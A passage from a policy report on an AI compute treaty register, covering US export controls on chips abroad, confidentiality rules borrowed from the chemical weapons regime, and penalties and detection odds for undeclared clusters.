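The best arrangement is probably for the host country to collect the full declaration and register the cluster, while the parent company files a yearly list in its home country. The list would give each foreign site's address, its approximate capacity and the host's receipt number. If American parents listed 60,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and Malaysia's register showed 45,000 at those addresses, the treaty body would know which sites to ask about. No country has such a rule for AI chips, and host countries would have to agree to it in the treaty for it to work smoothly.

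### American export controls

The United States already claims jurisdiction over chips in foreign data centers on a third ground, the origin of the chip. Its export rules apply to items that contain or depend on American technology, wherever they are. Mondaq warns that operators outside the United States may be liable if their buildings house restricted chips, even ones that belong to a tenant's subtenant.

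China rejects this kind of reach when it is the target. After the Commerce Department blacklisted about 80 organizations in March 2025, more than 50 of them Chinese, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the practice "seriously violates international law", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Yet in October 2025 China announced its own license requirement for foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, which it suspended the next month.

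#### From the diffusion rule to the rental rule

The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, was the broadest attempt. It would have required licenses to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, which would have given American officials a record of most new chips going abroad. The rule sorted countries into tiers, with easy terms for close allies and limits on quantity for most others. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The interim rule of November 16, 2026 formally rescinded it, along with its special authorization for approved data centers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

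Chinese companies had meanwhile been renting more restricted chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a law-firm commentary, describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. An October 2023 rule had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't specify whether this covered renting out the chips. The Bureau now maintains that it did, and that such rentals have therefore been illegal since 2023. The commentary is openly skeptical, and reasonably so, since the Bureau had asked for advice in 2023 on how to handle rented computing, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023).

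The new rule's license requirement for large rentals depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese. The requirement also applies after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if the operator changes who uses them. A Thai operator that had owned its chips for a year would need a US license to take on a large Chinese customer. Operators that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to obtain a license.

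The rule also comes close to a declaration of chips abroad. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, but American-headquartered recipients are exempt if they meet a monthly reporting requirement. The reports cover:

- the parties and their ultimate parents
- the final destination
- the product name, computing capacity and quantity
- the date of the transaction

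Adding up the reports month by month would give a rough count of new American-owned chips in those five countries. The reports would leave out chips delivered before the rule, as well as the serial numbers and network links that the MIRI register requires. But the exemption shows how a government can get information from a company's foreign operations without sending anyone abroad, because the company reports to avoid having to apply for a license.

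The Chip Security Act's location checks on exported chips could eventually allow a more direct comparison with a host's register, but the bill wasn't law in early December 2026. Mondaq reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it with overwhelming support and that the Senate had put a companion version in its defense bill. Hosts might accept a report from a parent company more readily than a signal from the hardware in their buildings. In July 2025, while Congress was discussing the idea, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or shutdown features, which Nvidia denied. According to Lau and colleagues, the company has since said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. Supplier contracts may therefore require location checks abroad before any law does.

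#### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore data-center company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, shows how far a government's power extends over companies and data centers abroad. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

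Investigators first sought information from a US company, Nvidia. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked it for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Visiting Megaspeed required Singapore's cooperation. American and Singaporean law enforcement visited the company in 2025, and Singapore's prime minister has said that the country's own investigation will continue, according to Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*.

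On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of organizations that need a license to receive goods under American export rules. The government will normally refuse the license. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. No court has found that any of the seven diverted chips.

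The seven companies would be difficult for any register to handle. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* lists three in Singapore (Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions), three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. Apex belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba and reportedly financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, one of the Malaysian companies. Yeni Safak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Apex obtains computing capacity in Southeast Asia for Alibaba. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and says that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

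If Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand all kept territorial registers, each register would list only the chips on that country's soil. If parent companies also had to declare their subsidiaries' chips, Swiftdata would file a list in Singapore covering all three countries. The treaty body could then compare that list and the three registers with Nvidia's sales records, and look for any chips that Nvidia had sold to the group but nobody had declared.

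The listing does much less than this. It makes new chips and spare parts hard to get, but it doesn't require anyone to say where the existing chips are. Even its effect on new chips is disputed. Gulf News reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, pointed out that the listing lacks the usual footnote covering foreign-made goods that use American technology. The Bureau replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

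Malaysia can require data centers on its territory to make disclosures that the United States can't easily compel. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers in the country would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such a rule would need only territorial jurisdiction, and it would apply to foreign-owned and Malaysian-owned data centers alike.

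## Protecting commercially sensitive information

Malaysia's planned disclosures would show its government how many AI chips foreign companies keep in the country's data centers. Under a treaty register, similar information would go to an international organization, where the governments of competing countries might see it. The chemical weapons treaty has had rules for this problem since 1997. They keep company data from the public and business competitors but let other member governments see a great deal of it.

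### Trade secrets, personal data and state secrets

Confidential business information means commercial facts whose disclosure would harm the company that supplied them. Trade secrets are a narrower group of facts that are valuable because competitors don't know them and that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Personal data identify a living person, and privacy law protects the data for that person's sake. A state secret is information a government has classified because its release could damage national security.

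The Iowa hall from the earlier example could involve all four kinds of protected information. The cloud provider's chip count is confidential business information, and an unusual method of cooling the servers might be a trade secret. The name and telephone number of the manager who signs the form are personal data. If an intelligence agency rented some of the chips, that would probably be a state secret. The provider could agree to publish its own chip count, but it could not consent on behalf of the manager or the agency.

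US chemical rules reduce disputes about what is confidential by listing it. The list in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Confidential Business Information* includes prices, research data, plant designs and anything that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals a site uses. A compute law could similarly list chip types and quantities. Without a list, companies would depend on the general exemption for commercial information in the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), so it would probably cover chip counts, but a company could be certain only after a lawsuit.

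### What each field would reveal

The table gives this report's judgment of who would gain most from learning each field of a compute register, since no government has ranked the fields by sensitivity. It includes the hardware details in MIRI's register and adds tenants, owners and planned transfers.

| Field | Who would gain most | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Thieves and saboteurs | Find small clusters in ordinary buildings |
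| Chip type and number | Competitors and chip suppliers | Estimate the owner's costs, capacity and dependence on one supplier |
| Serial numbers | Chip suppliers | Trace resold or smuggled chips to their present holder |
| Interconnects | A rival state and hackers | Estimate what the cluster could train, or look for flaws in the network equipment |
| Owner and operator | Competitors, slightly | Learn who finances whom |
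| Tenants | Other cloud providers | Approach the customers |
| Planned transfers | Thieves | Intercept a shipment |

The address of a large site is barely secret, since newspapers have covered the Abilene campus and rival states can find such sites by satellite. The address of a small cluster may be more sensitive because it could help thieves. A university basement with 24 H100s would hold about $750,000 worth of chips and probably have weaker locks than a commercial data center.

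Chip numbers matter more to competitors. If the Iowa provider told a customer that it could supply 2,000 more chips by spring, a competitor who had seen the register would know whether the provider had them. Nvidia knows how many chips it sold to the provider, but it may not know how many the provider bought from AMD, and that number would help Nvidia in the next price negotiation.

A declaration can give the speed of a cluster's interconnects without listing the model number of each network switch. A treaty body could judge the cluster's training capacity from the speed, while the model numbers would mainly help hackers.

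Transfer notices are the most sensitive information operators declare, but after a few days they have almost no value. The Iowa hall's 2,048 H100s would cost about $64 million, and Article V of the MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice before they are moved. American chemical law is a poor model here because its main secrecy provisions don't cover advance notices of Schedule 1 shipments. Export rules protect notices of exports, but importers have to mark what they consider confidential and explain how its release would harm them.

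The chemical forms are a better model for the other fields. BIS decided in advance which boxes on each form count as confidential. On the Schedule 2 forms, no box on the page that identifies the site is confidential, but every box on most of the later pages is. A company doesn't have to mark those boxes, but to protect anything else it must ask in a cover letter and explain the competitive harm that disclosure would cause.

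A compute statute would need to protect the addresses of small clusters on security grounds as well as commercial ones. The form for ordinary organic-chemical plants has no boxes that are automatically confidential, so a site's name and address get no special protection, although another exemption might apply. That is reasonable for a chemical plant with a sign at the gate. A hospital with three AI servers would have a stronger reason to hide its address, but the harm would be burglary rather than lost business, and a definition based on commercial harm might not cover that.

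### Secrecy at home

Section 404 of the U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act exempts confidential business information from freedom-of-information requests. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it faces up to five years in prison, and the government can seize property connected with the crime.

The exemption has four exceptions:

- The government passes information to the treaty body and other member states as the treaty requires.
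- A committee of Congress can have it if its chairman or its senior minority member asks in writing.
- Other federal agencies can have it to enforce the act "or any other law".
- The government can release it when it decides that disclosure is in the national interest.

Before releasing a company's confidential information in the national interest, the State Department normally has to give the company 30 days' notice. The company can object and have a hearing, and the department must announce its decision at least 10 days before the planned release date.

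The enforcement exception would worry cluster owners most. A company that declared its chips under a copy of this act would also be giving evidence to export investigators, the tax authorities and any other federal agency with a case against it. Other owners would therefore have something to lose, as well as Chinese owners of smuggled chips. Congress could get more honest declarations by allowing their use only for the compute treaty, but export officials would object to knowing less than another office in the same department.

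Section 404 also leaves a gap for state universities. It covers only requests to the federal government, so a state's open-records law would apply to a state university's own copy of its declaration. A journalist in Austin could ask the University of Texas for the document that the Commerce Department had refused to release. A compute statute should protect the university's copy as well as the federal one.

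### Secrecy at the treaty body

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) sets the international rules. The OPCW may require only the minimum data it needs. It must store the data, as far as it can, in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant, and may publish only general information unless the state concerned consents. Staff promise secrecy while they work there and for five years afterwards. The OPCW must notify a country at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about activities there.

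The OPCW's (2017) policy for applying the Annex has three levels of classification. Information is "restricted" if its release would harm a state or company, "protected" if the damage would be substantial, and "highly protected" if it would be serious. One of the policy's examples of highly protected information is a detailed list of customers and the quantities sold to each, and the tenants in a compute register are comparable to those customers. The state that supplies a document chooses its level. American policy is to mark everything about individual plants "protected".

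A document's classification determines how carefully people handle it, but has less effect on which governments receive it. The Annex requires the OPCW to give member states one another's annual declarations so that each can check that the others are complying. According to BIS, the OPCW does so on request. A chemical company in Ohio is therefore well protected from its competitors, but its only protection from the Chinese government is China's duty to handle the document according to its label.

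Under a handbook supplement from the OPCW (2008), nothing a member state submits, even if unclassified, can be released publicly without that state's consent. At that time, the OPCW asked states not to send classified declarations by email, mail or fax. Instead, a diplomat made an appointment and handed the papers to two staff members in a designated room. Hand delivery would not work for a register that listed millions of serial numbers and changed every 90 days, so a compute treaty body would need a secure electronic system, which hackers could attack remotely.

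#### Negotiated access during inspections

Inspectors see far more than any declaration contains, so the Annex lets the host government negotiate what they see. The government may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and the inspectors must consider its proposals. American plants may cover equipment or move it out of sight if the American officials escorting the inspectors agree that it is irrelevant. Inspectors must not record anything unrelated to the inspection. Photographs and site plans can stay in a locked cabinet at the plant between visits.

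A data center could use the same rules. Inspectors need to count servers, read a sample of serial numbers and see how the cables run. They don't need to see the control room screens or the customers' names on the cages, so the operator could cover them. The layout of the hall and the cooling equipment are harder to hide, and the operator may regard some of this as its best engineering. A host that covered too much would make the count impossible, so the Annex allows protective measures only if the state still demonstrates compliance.

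### Breaches and the chemical industry's verdict

The best-documented breach at the OPCW involved an investigation of a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, rather than company declarations. Internal documents about the investigation leaked in 2019. According to the OPCW (2020), outside investigators examined the leak from July 2019 to February 2020. *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds* reports that they interviewed 29 witnesses and that the two former employees they blamed refused to take part. The OPCW called the breaches "deliberate and premeditated". *Chemical weapons watchdog denies sexing up dossier*, published in the left-wing British newspaper Morning Star, quotes the director-general's complaint that "highly protected information" had reached people with no need to know it.

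The OPCW's secrecy agreements did not stop two people who thought the organization was wrong, and they would be even less likely to stop someone working for a government. Outsiders have also tried to get its information. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers whose rented car, parked next to the OPCW's headquarters, contained equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

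The chemical industry's opinion of the Chemical Weapons Convention's safeguards is only partly on record. While governments were still negotiating the treaty, Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, compared its inspections with those of earlier agreements and discussed the fear that it would put more confidential information at risk than any of them. American chemical makers worked with the negotiators on the inspection rules and later lobbied for ratification, which suggests that the safeguards satisfied them. It is harder to tell whether they are still satisfied. No leak of a company's declaration is publicly known, but a company that suffered one might not disclose it.

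### Weaker protection under other laws

The secrecy rule in section 705 of the Defense Production Act covers information that the president considers confidential or that the company asks to keep confidential. An official who leaks it faces at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, compared with up to five years in prison under the chemical act. The Defense Production Act has no accompanying international rules like the Confidentiality Annex, because Congress never intended companies' answers to be sent abroad.

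EU trade-secret law would do little to stop a government from disclosing a company's secrets. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 lets a company sue someone who steals or improperly publishes its secrets, but it doesn't affect laws that require companies to give information to public authorities or that let authorities release it. EU officials do have a general duty of professional secrecy under the EU's founding treaties, and EU institutions can refuse to release documents if doing so would harm commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favors release. Because officials would have to weigh each request separately, a compute regulation with its own secrecy article, like the one in the EU's energy rules, would be more predictable.

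The American data-center bills make publication the default. Nanette Barragán's bill would protect trade secrets and other confidential business information from publication, according to Saxena. But a data-center operator that did nothing might see its figures on a website, whereas a company that does nothing under the chemical act keeps its quantities secret. Publishing by default is sensible for water consumption but a bad rule for chip inventories.

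### Limiting what a competitor state learns

A compute treaty would have to include the United States and China, the two states that worry most about each other. A Chinese analyst at the treaty body might work on the American register, and her government might ask her for a copy. The American government could just as plausibly seek a copy of the Chinese register. The table shows how several designs would handle this case. None of them is in use for AI chips.

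| Design | What China would get officially | What the analyst could leak | What becomes harder to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical rules, unchanged | Every American entry, on request | The same entries | Little |
| Regional totals | Totals | Totals | Every individual site |
| Sealed entries | Entries opened on challenge | Entries opened on challenge | Total capacity and duplicate chips |
| Details kept on site | Addresses and rough size | The same, plus anything seen on visits | Movement of chips between sites |
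| Separate publication rules | No change | No change | No change |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules, China would hardly need an analyst on the treaty body's staff to get the American declarations, because it could request them itself. Limits on staff access are useful only if the treaty also limits what information other governments can receive.

Declaring only regional totals protects companies best. The American entry might read "Iowa, 11 clusters, 9,400 H100-equivalents". The total for a region with only one cluster would reveal that cluster's capacity, so the register would have to merge small regions, as census offices do. But inspectors could not choose a building to visit from the totals, and a state could leave out a 5,000-chip site without contradicting anything in the register. Totals would suit a first stage in which governments were only building confidence.

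#### Sealed entries

A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. The same data always give the same code, and the only way to work back from the code to the data is to guess. A company could keep its entry and send the treaty body only the hash. If the treaty body later challenged the entry, the company would hand it over and the treaty body would recalculate the hash. If the company had changed the figures, the two hashes would not match.

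*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a similar method for network traffic. Devices on a data center's outgoing and incoming cables would hash all the traffic, and a verifier could later demand the underlying data and check it in a secure facility. Applying the method to register entries is simpler in most ways, but the entries are easy to guess, which network traffic mostly isn't. With 1,400 known sites, 50 chip types and any count up to 100,000, there are 7 billion possible entries, and a single RTX 4090 gaming card can calculate roughly 20 billion common hashes a second. A government holding the hashes could therefore hash every possible entry in under a second and see which ones match. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it would prevent this, as long as the company kept the number secret until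 a challenge.

The treaty body would need to open only a small share of the entries to detect false ones. By Cankaya and colleagues' formula, if a fraction p of the entries are false, checking k of them at random finds at least one false entry with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If 3% of 5,000 entries were false, opening 100 would find at least one false entry about 95% of the time. Doing this after each quarterly update would open at most 400 entries a year, or 8% of the register. The two governments should draw the entries by a random procedure that neither controls. Otherwise, China could use its challenges to open the entries for the American sites that interested it most.

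Comparing an opened entry with its hash proves only that the company hasn't changed the entry, not that it was accurate. Inspectors would still have to visit sites to count the chips, and 400 visits would be twice the number of industry inspections the OPCW carried out in 2024. The check also can't detect undeclared clusters, because they have no entries.

The random numbers would also prevent the treaty body from noticing when two companies declared the same chip, because its serial number would produce two unrelated codes. Leaving out the random numbers would solve this but let Nvidia identify its chips, since it knows their serial numbers. The two governments could instead compare the serial numbers in a room that both guarded, using a computer that both had inspected and that reported only duplicates. Matching two lists needs only an ordinary computer, unlike rerunning AI training jobs,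 for which Scher and Thiergart call shared trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

#### Details kept on site

The OPCW's practice of leaving sensitive documents at the chemical plant would also suit serial numbers and network diagrams. The treaty body would hold each cluster's address and approximate size, and inspectors would read the rest during visits. Its analysts could then leak little that satellites and newspapers hadn't already shown, though inspectors could still memorize what they read. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can refuse particular inspectors in advance, but if the United States refused every Chinese inspector, China would have little reason to trust the results.

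Location checks built into chips could reduce the information the treaty body needs to hold. Scher and Thiergart note that these checks might reveal only a chip's general location. That would be enough to show that chips had not left Iowa, but not that they were still in the declared hall.

The best combination is probably to give the treaty body the address, the capacity and the speed class of the links, while serial numbers are sealed and full inventories stay on site. Tenants' names should stay with the national authority. China would then learn roughly how much computing power each American site has, which it needs to know to tell whether the United States is keeping the agreement. Baker and colleagues prefer companies to declare their use of chips through technology that preserves confidentiality, and they are mainly concerned about theft of models, data and code, none of which would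 be in the register.

#### Penalties for a leak

If the analyst leaked the register anyway, the American company could not sue the treaty body under the chemical model, because the Annex exempts the organization from liability. The company could sue its own government instead. Section 103 of the chemical act makes the United States liable when an OPCW employee's leak amounts to taking a company's property. The company must give a year's notice before suing, and the State Department seeks redress through diplomacy during that year. If the company then shows a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. Damages for a leaked chip count would probably be small, since the court considers whether the information was available elsewhere.

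The US attorney general can sue a foreign government that directed a leak. US law also provides for sanctions of at least ten years on the leaker and at least five years on a government that encouraged the leak, though the president can waive sanctions on governments for national security reasons.

These threats would have limited force against China. The United States already refuses to sell it weapons, so that sanction would add nothing, but losing American bank loans and landing rights would hurt. The Annex allows the director-general to waive a staff member's immunity in serious cases, but by then the analyst could be in Beijing, and China doesn't extradite its own citizens. Limiting what the analyst could see from the start would work better.

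### The costs of secrecy

Outsiders cannot correct a secret register. In 2024, OPCW inspectors found information to add to declarations in more than half of their industry visits. Neighbors and journalists could not have pointed out these gaps sooner because they could not see the declarations. AI data centers attract many amateur observers, including researchers who map them from satellite images and building permits. If the list of large sites were public, these observers would find missing ones for free.

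The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes reports on toxic releases factory by factory, and a company can withhold a chemical's name as a trade secret only if it justifies the claim. A compute register could similarly publish more, giving the name, operator and approximate size of every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Foreign governments can mostly find this information already, so companies would lose little, and owners of smaller sites would stay private.

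Secrecy can also hide a government's own failures. If the Commerce Department excused a well-connected company from filing, or lost a batch of declarations, the public would have no way to find out. The chemical act helps by letting a committee's senior minority member demand the data, which gives the opposition access. Many countries' legislatures have no such right.

Staff who think a register is false need a way to report it. In the Douma case, the director-general said the two former inspectors were "not whistle-blowers" and had acted because they could not win support for their view, according to the Daily Herald (2020). The dispute over the evidence reached the public through leaks. Baker and colleagues recommend narrow, non-public whistleblower programs. A compute treaty could let staff report a suspected false entry to cleared representatives of both the American and Chinese governments,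 who could order an inspection without publishing the entry.

Much of the need for secrecy would pass with time. The Confidentiality Annex calls for a "justified durability" of confidential status, and chips lose their commercial importance faster than chemical processes do. A competitor would gain almost nothing in 2032 from knowing how many H100s a company had in 2027. Releasing entries after five years, except for addresses still in use, would let researchers check the register's accuracy against sales records.

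## Penalties for failing to declare

A cloud provider that distrusts the secrecy rules or doesn't want to disclose some of its chips may not file a declaration. Most existing penalties for comparable failures are tiny compared with the price of AI hardware. At about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100 chips cost about $3.1 billion, while the maximum US fine for failing to file a chemical declaration is $9,624.

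An operator can declare a cluster late, falsely or not at all. If a cloud provider files a week late, the register is out of date until then. If it never files, the authority may notice the gap, but only if it knows about the data hall. If the provider declares 1,500 chips and has 2,048, the register looks complete even though it is wrong, so knowingly false declarations deserve the heaviest penalties.

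### Administrative, civil and criminal penalties

An agency imposes an administrative penalty itself, usually after offering the company a hearing before an administrative judge. For a civil penalty in the narrow sense, the government sues in an ordinary court and must show that the violation more likely than not occurred. A criminal penalty requires a prosecutor and proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it can include prison. American statutes call most money penalties "civil" even when an agency imposes them.

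Under the American chemical act, the Commerce Department's export enforcement office investigates and may offer to settle. If the company doesn't settle, the State Department issues a formal notice proposing a fine. The State Department's regulation, eCFR's *Subpart C—Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*, then gives the company 15 days to request a hearing, while the Commerce Department's regulation for the same cases, BIS's *Part 719*, allows 15 business days. A company that neither settles nor requests a hearing in time loses its right to appeal.

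A contested case takes longer. The company has 15 days to request a hearing and 30 days to answer the notice, the Secretary of State has 30 days to review the judge's decision, and the company has another 30 days to pay. These periods total 105 days, not counting the hearing. If a compute register required updates every 90 days, the company's next declaration would be due before its penalty for missing the last one.

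The government can also ask a court to order the company to file. This would probably be more useful for a register than the fine, because a judge can punish disobedience with a daily fine that has no fixed limit. The Bank of Nova Scotia's $1.8 million penalty built up this way, at $25,000 a day.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine people for fraud through its own judges, because the Constitution entitles them to a jury. A fine for a late declaration has little in common with a fraud case, but a fine for a knowingly false declaration is more similar. Congress should probably let the Commerce Department impose small fines itself and require it to go to court for large ones.

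### What comparable laws charge

The table compares the maximum penalties for failing to report with the $3.1 billion cost of 100,000 H100s. Most of the American amounts come from eCFR's *Part 6—Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation*. Agencies normally raise these amounts every January, but OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that the 2025 amounts still apply because a government shutdown prevented the collection of the October 2025 price data.

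| Law | Status | Maximum penalty | Share of $3.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical act | in force | $9,624 per violation, and a year in prison if knowing | 0.0003% |
| Defense Production Act | depends on renewal | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | 0.0003% |
| US trade statistics | in force | $1,740 a day, up to $17,412 | 0.0006% |
| US nuclear Additional Protocol act | in force | $39,106 per violation | 0.001% |
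| US foreign-investment surveys | in force | $59,114, with a minimum of $5,911 | 0.002% |
| US export controls | in force | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction | 0.01%, or up to 200% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | in force | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 97% if turnover is $100 billion |
| H.R. 10950 | bill | $1 million a day | 12% after a year |
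| H.R. 9183 | bill | no amount set | unknown |

The chemical act originally set the fine for a missing report at $5,000 and the fine for refusing an inspection at $25,000. Inflation adjustments have nearly doubled both, although Part 719 still lists the old figures. Refusing an inspection now costs up to $48,119, and each day counts as a new violation, so a plant that kept inspectors out for a year could owe $17.6 million. The fine for a missing report does not accumulate daily. A plant that never declared itself, and so gave inspectors no reason to visit, would owe at most $9,624 for each report it skipped.

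A compute statute has to specify what counts as one violation. Alexandru Bittner failed to report his foreign bank accounts for five years, and the government fined him $10,000 for each account in each year, or $2.72 million. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the $10,000 fine applied to each yearly report, which came to $50,000. If Congress set fines "per violation" in a compute statute without defining the term, a company that hid 100,000 chips could argue that it had committed a single violation by failing to file one form.

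The EU AI Act's fine is the only one in force that rises with a company's turnover. It applies to developers of general-purpose AI models, for example if they ignore a European Commission request for information or give a misleading answer. Owning a cluster does not by itself create a comparable duty. Turnover would also be a poor measure for some cluster owners, because a new company can own billions of dollars' worth of chips before it has any revenue, and its maximum fine would then be €15 million. EU competition law reduces this problem by counting the revenue of the whole corporate group.

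H.R. 10950 would apply the same maximum to missing, incomplete and misleading reports, according to Edwards. H.R. 9183 is much more lenient. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Environmental Protection Agency would first ask the operator to correct the failure, and could impose a penalty only if it still had no report six months after the due date. The amount would depend on the facility's size and the length of the delay. Six months may be reasonable for an annual report on water and electricity, but a compute register would be updated twice in that time.

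### How often governments have used the chemical penalties

No American fine for a missing chemical declaration seems to have become public. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a review of the first five years, reported more than 640 declarable plant sites and about 7,400 declarations and amendments sent to the OPCW. It described annual compliance reviews and some wrongly prepared forms, but mentioned no penalties. This is weak evidence that there were none, because a bulletin meant to encourage companies might leave them out. The Bureau was still planning to extend its compliance authority over undeclared facilities, which suggests that its early reviews concentrated on companies that had filed.

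Britain has prosecuted at least one case under its Chemical Weapons Act. Organic Intermediates was suspected of failing to notify the government, as the act requires, that it worked with a Schedule 2 chemical. The company went into liquidation in 2004, so prosecutors could not charge it. They charged its directors instead, which the act allows when directors' neglect caused the offense (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Directors prosecuted under Chemical Weapons Act*, 2008). The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero doesn't mention prosecutions in its report for 2025.

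Chemical companies have mostly filed, even though the fine gave them little reason to. Companies told the Bureau that an inspection cost them about $24,000 on average, nearly five times the fine for a missing report at the time. Legal departments, the threat of prosecution and the risk of embarrassment presumably did more than the fine to make companies file. These pressures might also work on a hospital with three AI servers, but they seem less likely to work on a company that expects to make billions from undeclared chips, because few chemical companies had anything comparable to gain from hiding a plant.

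### When a fine deters

In a simple model from the economics of crime, the owner compares the expected fine with the gain from not filing. The fine deters the owner when p × F is greater than G, where p is the chance of being caught, F is the fine and G is the gain.

An owner who only wants to avoid paperwork gains little by not filing. If a hospital needs ten hours for each update and an hour of staff time costs $100, it saves $1,000 by skipping one. The chemical fine of $9,624 is then enough to deter it if the chance of being caught is above about 10%.

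For an owner who wants to train a forbidden model, G could be enormous. The price of the chips is a rough stand-in. It may overstate the gain, since an owner who declared the chips could still rent them out for permitted work, or understate it if the forbidden model would be worth more than the hardware. Taking G as $3.1 billion for 100,000 chips, the fine would have to be:

- $3.4 billion if the chance of being caught was 90%
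- $6.2 billion if it was 50%
- $31 billion if it was 10%

The daily fine in H.R. 10950 would take more than nine years to reach the lowest of these figures, and by then the chips would be obsolete. Export law comes closest, because its maximum penalty is twice the value of the transaction. A fine of twice the chips' value deters if the chance of being caught is above 50%. Seizing the chips as well would lower that threshold to about 33%.

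American courts might not allow the seizure of undeclared chips. In 1994 Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash that he had not declared, and the government tried to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in 1998 that this would be an excessive fine, because the money was lawful and his only crime was failing to report it. An owner of undeclared but legally bought chips would make the same argument. Congress responded in 2001 by making it a separate crime to smuggle large amounts of cash. A compute statute could similarly prohibit concealing a covered cluster and include findings on why hidden clusters endanger the treaty, so that the offense was more than a failure to report.

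U.S. law also provides a precedent for scaling the fine to what the owner hid. Americans who willfully fail to report a foreign bank account can be fined half its balance.

### The chance of being caught

The 2026 count that Koopmanschap and Barten use traced 78% of AI chips to an owner. An authority could compare such a list with its declarations to find owners who had not filed. But 78% is too high an estimate of the share that could be traced for owners who plan to hide their chips. Much of the traced hardware belongs to large technology companies that would file anyway, and owners planning to hide chips would try to buy them second-hand or through a reseller.

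In another respect the figure is too low, because Epoch AI had no power to demand records, while a government could order Nvidia and its distributors to produce their sales invoices. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the untraced remainder could be traced too, leaving on the order of a million chips, or about 5%, unaccounted for. Even complete invoices would show only the first buyer, so the authority would also need to require sellers to report resales.

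Power records help with large sites, because few businesses draw so much electricity day and night. The exceptions include smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, of which the EIA has identified 137 in the United States, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The records therefore give the authority a list of addresses to write to. An owner who receives a letter has to declare the chips or lie about them, and lying can carry a much heavier penalty than failing to declare. Power records don't help with small clusters.

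The next table gives rough guesses based on this evidence, since nobody has measured how often a government would catch undeclared clusters. The last column shows the fine needed to deter an owner whose gain equals the price of the chips.

| Undeclared chips | Best evidence | Guess at the chance of being caught | Fine needed, as a multiple of the chips' price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 in one building | satellites, power and sales records | 90% | 1.1 |
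| 10,000 in one building | the same, but easier to disguise | 70% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 bought new | sales records | 50% | 2 |
| 100 bought second-hand | an employee who talks | 10% | 10 |

A determined owner could lower all these chances. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but nobody could rule it out with full confidence.

A fine of ten times the price of 100 chips would be $31 million, which would bankrupt most owners of that size, and courts might overturn it. Raising the chance of being caught is more practical. The authority could pick buyers at random from sales records every quarter and write to ask where their chips are. If each buyer had a 10% chance of selection each quarter, 57% would receive at least one letter within two years. Rewards for informants would help find buyers who don't appear in the records. The Securities and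 Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. Rewards would help least with smaller clusters, which employ fewer people who could report them and for which sales records are also weakest.

### Graduated penalties and honest mistakes

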